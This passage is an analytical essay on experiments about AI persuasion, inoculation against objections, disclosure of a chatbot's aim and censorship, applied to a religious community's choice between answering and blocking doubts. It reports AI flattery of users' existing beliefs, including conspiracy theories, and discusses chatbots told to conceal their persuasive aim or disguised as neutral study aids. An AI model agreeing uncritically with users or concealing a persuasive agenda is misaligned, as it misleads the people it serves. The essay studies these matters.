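In *Just the Facts* the full dialogue was only about 27% more effective than one message. The likeliest reason is that the message there replied to what the person had just written, whereas the 200-word messages did not. Much of the value of a conversation may simply be that the AI finds out what it has to answer. Hackenburg and colleagues also gave some models information about the person in advance, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it. On average this added less than half a percentage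 point. In theory a community should profit from knowing what each member needs to hear, but these results suggest that letting members ask may be worth more than building a file on them. (A year of intimate conversations might of course tell an AI more than a short questionnaire.)

As in the conspiracy experiments, most of the persuasion came from information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion. The most persuasive set-ups also tended to be the least accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the errors do not seem to have made it more persuasive. Telling a model to fabricate information produced more false claims but no more persuasion, and the number of false claims did not predict persuasion once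 the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. An AI answering doubts about policy could therefore probably stay truthful and lose little persuasiveness. When an AI argued for conspiracy theories, staying truthful reduced the effect by about two thirds, probably because there is much less true material supporting them.

The changes in political opinions faded more than the changes in conspiracy beliefs, with between 36% and 42% of the effect remaining after one month. This matters to a community because it determines whether a member needs one conversation or regular ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that a conversation adds 10 points to a wavering member's belief and that 40% of any gain survives each month. After one conversation, she keeps 4 points after a month and less than 1 point after three months. If she talks to the AI every month instead, and each conversation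 adds as much as the first, her belief eventually varies between about 17 points above its starting level just after a conversation and 7 points above it just before the next. None of these studies tested whether later conversations work as well as the first, because none gave people a series of conversations in support of the same belief. People might tire of the AI. In the study of AI arguing for conspiracy theories, frequent users of AI were harder to persuade in either direction.

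People can answer doubts in conversation too, so it matters how an AI compares with a skilled human. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight hours each. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. The AI's lead over debaters who had since received extra coaching disappeared when the researchers limited it to human length and speed.

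This suggests that an AI is more persuasive because it supplies more information in the time available, not because it is better at arguing. The debaters were also strangers typing to each other, which is the setting that suits an AI best. A pastor who baptised the member's children can draw on a trust that the debaters didn't have, and the experiments didn't measure how much difference that trust makes.

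### Changing what people do

A community may care about attendance and donations as much as belief, and the two need different tactics. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions. In two experiments with 14,779 people, signing rose by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But there was no detectable correlation between how much a version of the conversation increased support for a petition and how much it increased signing (0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second). Focusing on information about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures.

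With so few versions to compare, a moderate link could have gone unnoticed. The correlations also compare types of conversation, so they don't show that individuals sign petitions they disagree with. The researchers found that attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. An AI that reminds loyal members to come on Sunday could therefore increase attendance without resolving anyone's doubts, and leaders who judged it by attendance would mistake membership retention for belief.

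A member may also come to believe more firmly and still not want to defend the belief in public. Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after an AI promoted it. Three of the four models substantially raised private belief. With each of those three, the share of people willing to post in the theory's favour rose by less than 9 percentage points, and these rises could be due to chance.

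### From strangers to members

Researchers paid strangers to take part in these experiments, usually for one sitting. A member has often held the belief since childhood, and friends, marriage and work may depend on it. The evidence on important beliefs is thin. In the 2024 study, the effect on such beliefs was 5.8 points, less than half the average. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, the dialogue lowered very important beliefs by 9.8 points and less important ones by 14.7, a gap that could be due to chance. Even those very important beliefs were conspiracy theories, and few people would lose their families by giving one up.

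If beliefs at the centre of a person's life are harder to change, outside persuasion is less of a danger, but the case for answering doubts with a chatbot is also weaker. Many members would have kept their belief anyway, and a chatbot that talked to them would get credit for it. The chatbot would mainly make a difference to wavering members. The uncertain people whom Costello and colleagues studied are more like these members than like devout ones, although a wavering member still has a reason to want the belief to be true.

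Raising someone's belief is also different from making it last. A member who starts at 95 out of 100 can gain at most 5 points, so comparing her belief before and after would show almost no effect even if the answers had made her much harder to dissuade. Only a later challenge, like the one that ends the proposed four-way test, would show that. The correction that followed the promotion of conspiracy theories is the closest to such a challenge, and the AI's case gave no visible protection against it. But everyone who heard the case also got the correction, so nobody knows how far the correction alone would have lowered belief, and the experiment gives no value for s.

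A real challenge could also be harder to withstand than the retention model assumes. After the dialogue in *Just the Facts*, 23% of people had crossed the midpoint of the scale. That is a much smaller step than losing a faith, but an AI opponent may well be more dangerous than a critical article. If the opponent can also answer the community's replies, s would fall, while a filter that kept the opponent out completely would work as well as before. A more hostile outside world would then affect which method wins. None of these experiments had two AIs with opposite aims talk to the same person over months, so we don't know how well a community's answers would hold up against an opponent who stays in the conversation.

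### Why a true belief may be easier to defend

Whether the answers hold up probably depends partly on whether the belief is true. When the AI in the first experiment of Costello and colleagues promoted a theory, a fact-checking AI rated 26.5% of its relevant claims as false. A member who checked three of those claims at random would have about a 60% chance of finding at least one falsehood. Under the rule of accuracy, the share was 5.9% and her chance would be about 17%. (Both calculations treat the claims as independent.) Someone defending a false belief must either make false claims that the member might check, or say only true things and leave out whatever weakens the case, which works until the member asks about it. Someone defending a true belief can usually answer further questions without contradicting earlier answers.

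But a true claim can lack good evidence, as when an innocent man has no alibi, and a false doctrine can have centuries of learned argument behind it. The experiments can't separate the effect of truth from the effect of documentation, because 91% of the theories that participants named were false according to the same AI fact-checker, and the chatbots had learned from a written record full of rebuttals. They show that a well-documented position is easier to argue for honestly than a badly documented one. A true belief that most experts reject might do as badly as the conspiracy theories did. Truth will probably also make less difference to a belief that hardly anyone can check, such as the belief that Smith was a prophet, than to a belief about the age of the Earth, which geology can test directly.

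## Experiments on preparing people for objections

The chatbot experiments mostly measured belief right after a conversation, or weeks later when nobody had challenged it in between. In an older line of research, psychologists prepare people to defend a belief, attack the belief later, and measure how much of it remains. These experiments come closer to measuring belief retention than persuasion experiments do.

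Severin and Tankard's *Communication Theories* (1979) describes an early experiment that the psychologists Lumsdaine and Janis published in 1953. Participants heard one of two versions of a recorded radio programme arguing that Russia was at least five years from making atomic bombs in quantity. The one-sided version gave only supporting arguments, such as Russia's lack of industry. The two-sided version also briefly mentioned opposing points, such as Russia's uranium mines and its many top scientists. A week later, half of each group heard another speaker argue that Russia had probably already developed the bomb, partly with arguments new to both groups.

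| Programme | Net change in opinion without the second speaker | Net change after the second speaker |
|---|---|---|
| **One-sided** | 64% | 2% |
| **Two-sided** | 69% | 61% |

Net change here is the share of people who moved towards the programme's view minus the share who moved away. If the experiment had not included the second speaker, Lumsdaine and Janis would have concluded that mentioning the other side makes little difference.

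In this research, a one-sided message is one that leaves out the opposing case. An AI that defends a single position whatever the evidence can still give two-sided messages by raising objections and arguing against them. If it is instructed never to raise objections, Lumsdaine and Janis's result for their one-sided programme suggests that opposing arguments could quickly undo its influence. But the participants in that study had held the opinion for only a week and had no stake in it, so they resemble recent converts more than lifelong members.

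### Why an unchallenged belief may be fragile

William McGuire, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, developed a theory of why mentioning objections helps. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961), he assumes that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding counterarguments, and seldom by building up reasons. Avoidance keeps them very confident but, as he wrote in a related paper, "unpracticed in their defense", so a strong objection does a lot of damage once they can't avoid it. He compares them to someone who grew up in a germ-free environment and is then exposed to a virus.

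Giving more reasons for a belief to people who have never heard it questioned should not help much, because they find the reasons obvious and pay little attention. Presenting an objection and then refuting it in detail should help more. The refutation makes that objection less plausible, and the shock of hearing the objection shows people that their belief is open to attack, which motivates them to look for support. McGuire called this inoculation, a term from medicine.

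The theory implies that a community that blocks objections leaves its members more vulnerable to the ones that get through. McGuire thought people avoid objections to their beliefs on their own. A filter keeps objections from all the members, and the longer it works, the less practice they have at answering them. In the retention model, r measures how much more harm an objection does when it gets past a filter. If McGuire is right, r would be above 1 even if members never resented the filter or drew any conclusion from it.

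### The first tests

McGuire and his colleague Demetrios Papageorgis tested the theory in 1961 on what they called cultural truisms, beliefs that hardly anyone around them disputed. One was that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal if possible. In the first session, participants either read or wrote material defending some of these beliefs. Two days later, they read strong arguments against those beliefs. Severin and Tankard report participants' average belief on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 15 (definitely true).

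| Preparation | Average belief |
|---|---|
| No preparation and no attack | 13.26 |
| Refuted objections, then the attack | 10.33 |
| Supporting arguments, then the attack | 7.39 |
| No preparation, then the attack | 6.64 |

Among people who had not been prepared, the attack lowered belief from near certainty to slightly below the midpoint of the scale. Preparing people with supporting arguments prevented about 11% of that drop, and preparing them with refuted objections prevented about 56%.

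In this experiment, the attack used the same objections that the preparation had refuted, but no community can foresee every objection. Papageorgis and McGuire therefore ran another experiment in which some attacks used different objections. The protection against these was almost as strong, and the difference was not significant. They had expected this because seeing some objections fail might make later ones less credible, and people who notice that a belief is vulnerable might look for more reasons to hold it.

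McGuire's next experiment gave a less encouraging result. He had 168 students read defences and attacks of about 600 words each in one two-hour session. Some read the defence before the attack and others after it. Belief averaged 12.44 among students who read neither and 9.94 among those who read only the attack.

| Defence | Attack used the objections the defence refuted | Attack used other objections |
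|---|---|---|
| Refutation before the attack | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Refutation after the attack | 12.31 | 9.62 |
| Refutation and supporting arguments before the attack | 11.51 | 11.25 |
| Refutation and supporting arguments after the attack | 12.19 | 11.66 |
| Supporting arguments alone before the attack | n/a | 10.54 |
| Supporting arguments alone after the attack | n/a | 10.42 |

Refutation alone prevented nearly all the damage from the objections it dealt with, but none of the damage from others. Adding supporting arguments prevented most of that damage too. McGuire suspected that refutation alone had failed against the other objections because people need time to find support for a belief they have never had to defend. This experiment gave them no time, while the earlier ones had given them two days or a week.

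The rows for defences after the attack matter most here, because an AI that answers doubts usually hears about an objection after the member does. Refuting an objection afterwards worked as well as refuting it beforehand, at least within one session, but only when the reply addressed that objection. Students who read an attack and then a refutation of something else ended up no better off than those who got no reply. A member who asks about Joseph Smith's wives and receives a polished defence of the Book of Mormon may be in the same position. An AI has an advantage over a youth curriculum here because it can answer the question the member asks, while the curriculum's writers have to guess what the question will be.

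### The replication

McGuire and Papageorgis reported too few statistics to show exactly how large their effect was. In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 679 Dutch students and a preregistered analysis plan. The students read about two truisms, that antibiotics have been of great benefit and that investing in education is important. The attack came two to seven days later.

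| Preparation | Belief before the attack | Belief after the attack | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted objections | 12.91 | 11.51 | 1.40 |
| Supporting arguments | 13.38 | 10.97 | 2.40 |
| None | 13.13 | 10.91 | 2.22 |

Fransen and colleagues count this as a largely successful replication, because belief fell least among students who had read refuted objections. On antibiotics alone, though, belief did not fall significantly less in that group than in the group with no preparation.

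A community would care more about where belief ends up than about how far it falls. By that standard the benefit is smaller, because the students who read refuted objections also started lower. They finished 0.60 points above the unprepared group, so reading refuted objections prevented about 27% of the damage, compared with 56% in the original study. Supporting arguments made people more confident at first, but prevented about 3% of the damage once someone disagreed with them.

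The design may also make inoculation look more effective than it is. Fransen and colleagues measured belief after the preparation and didn't invite back anyone who scored below 10 on either topic, which excluded 188 people. If reading about objections had pushed some students below 10, the experiment would have dropped the students whose belief the preparation had weakened. The three groups ended up with 233, 234 and 212 students, so there is no sign that this happened often.

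Fransen and colleagues compare their results with a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which statistically combined many studies. It also found that inoculation protected people, on average by about 0.4 standard deviations more than no preparation and about 0.2 standard deviations more than reading supporting arguments. Both effects are modest, and some studies found no benefit or a negative effect. Refutations protected about equally well against the objections they covered and against others, which supports Papageorgis and McGuire's result over that of the one-session experiment. Making people feel more threatened did not reliably protect them better, although it should have if the shock of an objection is what motivates people to defend the belief.

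### What this implies for blocking

None of these experiments blocked access to outside material or used an AI to answer doubts, so they don't compare the two methods directly. The groups with no preparation are the closest match to members whose outside material is filtered. Their belief stayed high when it wasn't attacked. In McGuire's one-session experiment, it stayed higher than in any of the 14 groups that had both a defence and an attack, so a filter that blocked every objection would preserve belief better than any kind of answering he tried.

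Real filters leak, and the retention model shows how much that matters. The closest equivalent to s, the share of objections that answers defuse, is the share of the damage that preparation prevented. In the earlier worked example, the filter stops 70% of objections and answering raises exposure by 10%. With s at 56%, as in the original experiment, answering keeps more believers if r is above about 1.6. With s at 27%, as in the replication, r has to be above about 2.7. If the AI offers only supporting arguments, r has to be above 3 on either experiment's figures. So these experiments favour answering over blocking only if the answers deal with actual objections, and even then only if objections that get past a filter do considerably more harm than usual. (An average on a 15-point scale is also a rough stand-in for the share of people who still believe.)

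The retention model also treats the extra exposure to objections as a drawback of answering. In McGuire's experiment, students who read refutations and faced no attack averaged 11.30, compared with 12.44 for students who read nothing. That difference could be due to chance. Chance probably explains at least some of it, because students who read the same kind of refutation and then faced the attack averaged higher, at 12.16. In the replication, students who had read refuted objections believed significantly less before the attack than those who had read supporting arguments, but not significantly less than those who had read nothing. The drawback therefore looks small, and it arises mainly with curricula that raise objections with everybody, because a member who brings a doubt to a chatbot already has it.

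McGuire's refutations were also detailed and backed by what looked like facts. None of these experiments compared good refutations with weak ones, so they can't show how weak an answer has to be before it does more harm than silence. Lumsdaine and Janis's two-sided programme did well even though it mentioned the other side only briefly, but its listeners had little reason to care.

### From toothbrushing to faith

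McGuire doubted that all his results would apply to controversial beliefs. He thought that people who know their belief is disputed should already be motivated to use supporting arguments, and that they might avoid refutations because these remind them of the case against it. Two later studies suggest that refutation can still work. Szybillo and Heslin (1973), in *Resistance to Persuasion*, tested refutation and supporting arguments on a controversial issue in marketing. Both helped, but refutation again worked better. Quereshi and Strauss (1980), in *Immunization of a controverted belief through group discussion*, had people defend a disputed position in a group, and the results favoured inoculation.

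*Inoculating Resolve* (2022) reports that messages designed to protect people's New Year resolutions made them feel that the resolutions were under threat, but did not strengthen their attitudes, their confidence or their intention to keep them. Preparing people for objections may also fail in communities whose beliefs come with demanding habits, such as daily prayer or giving up alcohol. A member may lapse because the habit is tiring, and refuting objections does not make it less tiring.

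Whether a belief is a truism depends on who is around to dispute it. When Fransen and colleagues tested McGuire's original four on Dutch students, the averages ranged from 6.25 to 11.73, so none was still a truism by his standard. A belief that most of the world rejects can still be a truism in an isolated community. A child in Shlegeris's homeschooling community who had never heard anyone doubt that the Earth is young would be much like McGuire's students. McGuire's results might apply better to her than to a Mormon in Sweden, whose neighbours mostly don't share his faith. Unlike a student who changed their mind about toothbrushing, though, she might lose her family if she gave up her belief.

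The attacks were also artificial, because students had to read them and they came from an authoritative-sounding stranger. McGuire thought it risky to apply his findings to people who seek out objections themselves or hear them from friends, and Mattsson did both.

### How long protection lasts

In most of these experiments, the attack came within a week of the preparation. In the meta-analysis, protection was about as strong after a short delay as it was immediately, but weaker after two weeks. A community that wants to keep members for decades would have to repeat the preparation.

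Faunalytics' research summary *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* covers recent studies that tested such repetitions, or boosters, after preparing people against misinformation with a text, a game or a video. In the text and game studies, people who had received a booster did not do significantly better than others after 30 days. In the video study, a booster designed to refresh people's memory of the lesson preserved the full original effect. Memory also predicted lasting protection better than motivation did. If forgetting is the main problem, an AI has an advantage over a course of lessons, because the member can ask it again when the objection comes up.

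Unlike McGuire's, many newer programmes teach people to recognise manipulative techniques, such as scapegoating and false choices, without addressing a particular belief. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) describes a field experiment that showed 90-second videos of this kind to about 5.4 million YouTube users and made viewers better at spotting manipulation. Fransen and colleagues object that someone can recognise a message as misleading and still be influenced by it. These programmes also carry a risk for community leaders, because a member who has learned to spot scapegoating may notice it in a sermon.

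### Chatbots that agree

Komissarov wants to use inoculation to protect people from AI. He taught courses together with a voice assistant built on Anthropic's Claude and deliberately exposed students to AI mistakes, such as invented references. He writes that by the end, they trusted the AI in some areas and checked it in others. These are his informal observations, and he calls this use of the theory untested. The courses show that an AI can help deliver this kind of preparation, but they don't measure how well it works.

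He also summarises a 2026 analysis by Sharma and colleagues, who searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases where the AI might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. The most common mechanism was the AI agreeing with what the user already thought, including conspiracy theories. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for such harm.

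If McGuire's results carry over, a chatbot that simply agrees with a believer works like his supporting arguments. Those arguments raised belief more than any other defence when nobody attacked it, to 13.48 in the one-session experiment, but left it at about 10.5 after an attack. Nobody in that experiment talked to an AI, and agreement from a chatbot personalized to the member might have a stronger effect than a 600-word essay. But a community that chose its chatbot by user ratings, or by how sure members felt afterwards, could easily choose one that protects their belief poorly. To test that protection, its leaders would have to let someone argue against the belief and check who still held it a month later, and they might lose some believers by doing so.

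## Experiments on telling people that the AI takes a side

In most of the chatbot experiments, researchers told people they would talk to an AI, sometimes adding that it was neutral, and the AI then argued for one position. These people had no warning that the AI would take a side, whereas a member who opens an app with the church's name on it knows roughly what the app is for. If the AI was persuasive partly because it seemed impartial, a community's chatbot would be less persuasive, and s, the share of objections that answers defuse, would be lower than those experiments suggest.

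### The label and the purpose

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this on 1,500 British adults in the last week of July 2026. Each person rated one of 60 policies, talked with a chatbot for two to six rounds, and rated the policy again. The researchers presented the chat as outreach from an unnamed campaign for the policy. They instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence, and not to mention that it was trying to persuade.

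The chatbot was not told which group a participant was in, so the groups differed only in what they read on the screen. The control group read nothing about the chatbot. A second group spent at least ten seconds on a card saying they were about to talk to an AI, and a banner repeated this during the chat. The third group's card also said that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", named the policy it would promote, quoted its instructions, and said it had been told to hide its aim.

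| What people read | Rise in support for the policy (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the chatbot | 12.6 |
| That it was an AI | 13.1 |
| That it was an AI, plus its aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made practically no difference, and the experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The most likely reason is that the label gave people no new information, since 98% of the control group knew they had been talking to a chatbot. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to tell users when they are dealing with an AI. This evidence suggests that a community in Europe could comply without making its chatbot noticeably less persuasive.

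Telling people the AI's aim halved the effect. Compared with people who saw only the AI label, those who knew the aim rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale. They also reported 0.49 points more counterarguing (looking for flaws and arguing back in their heads). In the chat itself, 15.5% typed a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", about twice the share in the other groups. They felt 5 points colder towards the chatbot on a 100-point scale, but were not significantly angrier. They seem to have become more sceptical without feeling wronged.

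About a fifth of the third group did not correctly recall the disclosure afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that among people who took it in, the disclosure reduced persuasion by 8.6 points, compared with 6.8 for the whole group.

People who knew the campaign's aim also found its methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against organisations that use them. Losing some goodwill in this way would probably matter more to a church than to a political campaign, because members' opinions affect a church for decades, while a campaign may be over in a month.

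In the retention model's worked example, halving s, the share of a member's doubts that the answers settle, from 50% to 25% would raise the yearly loss under answering from 1.1% to about 1.65%. After twenty years, 72% of members would still believe, falling to 66% after the last objection that everyone meets. With blocking, the figures were 83% and 71%. Blocking would therefore keep more members even after the last objection, whereas answering kept more at that point when s was 50%. This is only a rough guide, because halving a shift in strangers' opinions about a policy need not halve s.

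There are also reasons to think the loss in a community would be smaller. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose policies on which an AI had already proved persuasive, so there was more persuasion to lose. They also note that people may stop paying attention to a notice they see repeatedly, and members who used the chatbot every week would see it repeatedly. The card revealed the aim, the method and the instruction to conceal the aim all at once, so the experiment can't show which of them put people off, and a chatbot that openly argued for the church would have no such instruction to reveal.

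### A warning about AI in general

A warning can work without mentioning the particular chatbot. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, reports two experiments on Americans. In one, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, a model from Elon Musk's AI company. Before the chat, some participants read a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side. In the second experiment, a further group was also told which side the AI would argue.

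Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%). In the housing experiment, the reduction was 1.8 points. In the other experiment, the general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and the warning that also told people which side the AI would take reduced it by 3.5 points. The difference between those two warnings could easily be due to chance, so apparently knowing that an AI might have a side was enough to reduce its influence.

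The warning did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI as a whole, which fell by 0.8 points out of 100. But Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warning made people less willing to believe accurate information, which they leave to later research. The British experiment gives some reason for concern, because the chatbot had the same instructions in every group, so any accurate arguments it made were probably also less persuasive to people who knew its aim. If members discount everything a chatbot tells them because it takes a side, a community benefits less from answering honestly.

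Research on inoculation, which prepares people against misinformation, is more reassuring. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments in which inoculation helped people tell reliable from unreliable material without making them distrustful in general. It also cites five studies in which people learned to spot emotional manipulation but got no better at telling true from false unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most of this research used fixed material such as posts and articles, so the results may not carry over to conversations in which an AI mixes good answers with slanted ones.

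Community leaders could use the same warning against outside chatbots. A pastor could truthfully tell his congregation that somebody may have set up an outside chatbot to change their minds, which is close to Orchinik and Rand's text. If the effect carried over, the warning would remove about half of such a chatbot's influence, and the pastor would not have to block it or refute any objections. The warning resembles Begby's evidential pre-emption, except that it is about what AI systems can do and makes no claim about the critics' evidence. The pastor's difficulty is that the same warning applies to his own church's chatbot.

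### Why disclosure made little difference in another experiment

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found no reliable loss of persuasion when people knew the AI's aim. The measured loss was 1.8 points, only about 16% of the whole effect. Orchinik and Rand measured the same loss in their housing experiment, where a much larger sample made it easy to detect.

The sample may have been too small to confirm a modest loss of effect, but the AI probably didn't lose half its effect when people knew its aim. Costello and colleagues calculate a probability of at least 97% that it kept half or more. Their debate version, which also revealed the aim, supports this. Across the two groups that knew the aim, people moved by about 10.5 points, almost as far as the 10.9 points in the standard conversation.

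Wording is one possible explanation. The disclosure in *Just the Facts* was a single sentence, followed by requests to be open and to remember that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental". Participants were not told that the AI might manipulate them, as Orchinik and Rand's participants were, or that it had orders to conceal its purpose, as the British participants were. If a church announced only that "this assistant explains and defends our teaching", its wording would be closer to the mildest of these.

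The effect of disclosure may also depend on the kind of claim. On housing or taxes there are respectable arguments on both sides, so someone who learns that the speaker is partisan can infer that the speaker has left out good arguments. Many conspiracy theories depend on particular facts. For example, the flag on the Moon seemed to fly because a rod along its top edge held it out, and that explanation is just as good when it comes from a partisan. Orchinik and Rand suggest that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs. If they are right, disclosure would make a Mormon chatbot only slightly less persuasive when it explains what the records show about Joseph Smith's marriages, but would reduce its persuasiveness more when it argues that he was a prophet.

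No experiment has varied the wording and the topic together, so nobody knows how much each contributes. The experiments also used different AI models and different pools of participants. Trust in AI seems to play some part. When Costello and colleagues combined three experiments, each point of trust on a seven-point scale was associated with a further 2.1-point fall in belief. But belief still fell by 10.7 points among people with relatively low trust, so the effect did not depend on people seeing the AI as an authority.

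### Machines as religious sources

Believers may object to a machine even if they don't object to its bias. At the Kodaiji temple in Kyoto, a robot named Mindar, built to look like the Buddhist deity of mercy, has preached since 2019. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 398 visitors who had just heard either Mindar or a human priest. Each visitor was given 1,000 yen and could donate any part of it to the temple. Of those who had heard the robot, 68% gave something, compared with 80% of those who had heard a priest. Visitors also rated the robot as less credible than the priest (3.1 versus 3.5 on a five-point scale).

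The visitors had chosen which preacher to hear, and only 39% of Mindar's audience believed in God, compared with 62% of the priest's. The difference in donations remained after Jackson and colleagues adjusted for this, but the sermons were different too. They therefore ran a second study at a Taoist temple in Singapore, where a robot preached on some randomly chosen days and a human on others, using an identical sermon. The 239 visitors rated the robot more than a point less credible on the five-point scale. On the robot's days they also donated less, were less willing to hand out flyers, and rated the temple itself 0.8 points less credible. As in the British experiment, people thought less of the institution behind the machine. (The study lasted only two weeks, and anything else that set the robot's days apart would have affected all the visitors on those days, so the result is less certain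 than 239 separate assignments would make it.)

Jackson and colleagues explain the results with the theory that people learn a faith more readily from someone who makes sacrifices that would be pointless without belief. Examples are a celibate priest and a parent who keeps strict dietary rules. A robot has no faith and makes no sacrifices for one. Jackson and colleagues also cite research in which former believers who had seen more of these sacrifices in childhood had stayed religious for longer.

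However, Mindar is a poor stand-in for a chatbot that answers doubts, because it delivers the same 25-minute sermon each time. The study also took place during the pandemic, before chatbots like today's existed. In a third experiment, which Medical Xpress (2023) summarises, 274 American Christians read a sermon online. Those who believed an AI had generated it found it less credible, and they also thought that an AI had less capacity to think or feel like a human.

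This seems to conflict with the British finding that an AI label makes no difference, but a sermon depends far more on the speaker's conviction than a case for a housing policy does. Costello and colleagues note that in the *Just the Facts* line of research, people changed their conspiracy beliefs about as much whether they thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. A machine may therefore be at a greater disadvantage when bearing witness to a faith than when answering a question about that faith's history. Jackson and colleagues measured donations and other signs of commitment, and make no claim about strength of belief.

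More recent evidence on religious users is thinner. *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026) reports that some participants liked AI as a prayer assistant because it was outside their social circle, so they could take its guidance without risking their reputation. Others doubted that it could be impartial. One feared "cult-like influences" on prayer, and another worried that arguing with an AI would put it between the user and God. A community's chatbot would have to overcome these concerns, but the remarks don't show whether its answers would keep anyone in the faith.

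### A partisan sponsor whom members trust

None of the experiments on disclosure used a sponsor that participants already trusted, or one they were known to distrust. The British campaign had no name, Orchinik and Rand named no sponsor, and Costello and colleagues presented the chat as research on how people and AI interact. Only the robot preachers spoke for an institution whose visitors might be expected to trust it, but the researchers compared machines with people and did not vary what anyone knew about the speaker's purpose.

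A church's members already know which side it is on. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite research on advertising in which disclosure added little when the persuasive purpose was obvious, so a notice on the church's chatbot might change nothing. But this could also mean that the chatbot is already less persuasive, because its users know its purpose without being told. The main question these experiments leave open is whether trust in the church makes up for that. Researchers could test this by giving members the same chatbot under their own church's name, under another organisation's name and under no name.

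Members also differ from most participants in what they want to be true. Orchinik and Rand's AI argued against people's initial opinions unless those were near the middle of the scale, whereas a community's AI would defend something the member has long believed. In the British experiment, people who fully supported a policy beforehand reported about one point less counterarguing than neutral people did. That difference is roughly twice the increase that disclosure caused. Many doubting members are probably still closer to support than to neutrality, so they might argue less with a partisan answer than an outsider would.

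A community could also disguise its chatbot as a neutral study aid and keep the full effect until members found out. The evidence on late discovery is limited. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers waited until people had picked a book before telling them which products were sponsored. The share who kept their book fell by 3.2 percentage points in one condition and 1.2 points in another, though the smaller drop could be due to chance. So people may stand by a choice even after they learn that someone was steering them. But those shoppers had no further dealings with the seller, while a member who discovered the disguise would still have to decide whether to believe the chatbot's next answer.

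## Laboratory experiments on censorship

A chatbot can lose some of its influence when people know that it takes a side. Censorship may have a weakness too, because banning material can make people curious about it and even incline them to agree with it. Psychologists began testing this in the early 1970s by telling students that somebody had stopped them from hearing a speech, then asking what they thought of its message.

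### Two theories of how people react to a ban

The psychologist Jack Brehm published reactance theory in 1966, and *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) describes it in four steps. First, a person has a freedom, something she knows about and feels able to do, such as listening to a podcast by former members of her church. Second, someone threatens or removes that freedom, as when her pastor forbids the podcast. Third, this arouses reactance, which psychologists now usually measure as a mixture of anger and critical thoughts. Fourth, she tries to restore the freedom, for example by listening anyway, encouraging a friend to listen, or turning against the pastor. The podcast also often seems more attractive to her than before.

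The theory covers opinions as well as actions. If people feel that a ban on a speech threatens their freedom to agree with the speaker, they can assert that freedom by moving towards the speaker's view.

Fritz Heider's balance theory, from 1958, makes a different prediction. It assumes that people want their opinions to fit their likes and dislikes, so they tend to agree with people they like. Censoring a speech shows that the censor opposes it, so an audience that dislikes the censor should move towards the speech's position, and an audience that likes him should move away from it. The two theories disagree only when the audience likes the censor, which is usually the case when religious leaders censor what their own members hear.

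### The experiments of 1971 and 1973

In 1971, Ashmore, Ramchandra and Jones told students that the dean had censored a speech they had been due to hear. Worchel, Arnold and Baker (1975), in *The Effects of Censorship on Attitude Change*, report that these students agreed with the unheard speech more than a control group did, whether or not they had agreed with its position beforehand. This result fits reactance theory, but it also fits balance theory if the students disliked the dean.

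In 1973, Worchel and Arnold told students that either a group they liked or a group they disliked had censored a speech on an issue about which the students were neutral. In both cases, the students became more eager to hear the speech and moved towards its position, as reactance theory predicts.

In another part of the experiment, the experimenter said he would overrule the censor and play the speech anyway. With their freedom to hear it restored, the students now sided with censors they liked. Compared with students who knew nothing about the objection, those told that a liked group had objected were less keen to hear the speech and disagreed with it more, while those told that a disliked group had objected were keener to hear it and disagreed with it less.

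A trusted leader might therefore do better to say that he disapproves of a book than to remove it. His disapproval would work like Begby's evidential pre-emption, in which a speaker warns against the other side without refuting it. But the censor in the experiment tried to impose a ban and someone else overruled him, so the result may not apply to a leader who only gave advice.

### The 1975 experiment

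Worchel and Arnold then worked with Michael Baker to test whether reactance always outweighs people's liking for a censor. They recruited 194 psychology students at the University of North Carolina and discarded the data of seven who became suspicious. The students arrived in groups of three to five, expecting to hear a recorded speech. The speech argued either that police should never be allowed on university campuses, which most students disagreed with, or that mixed dormitories benefit university life, which most agreed with.

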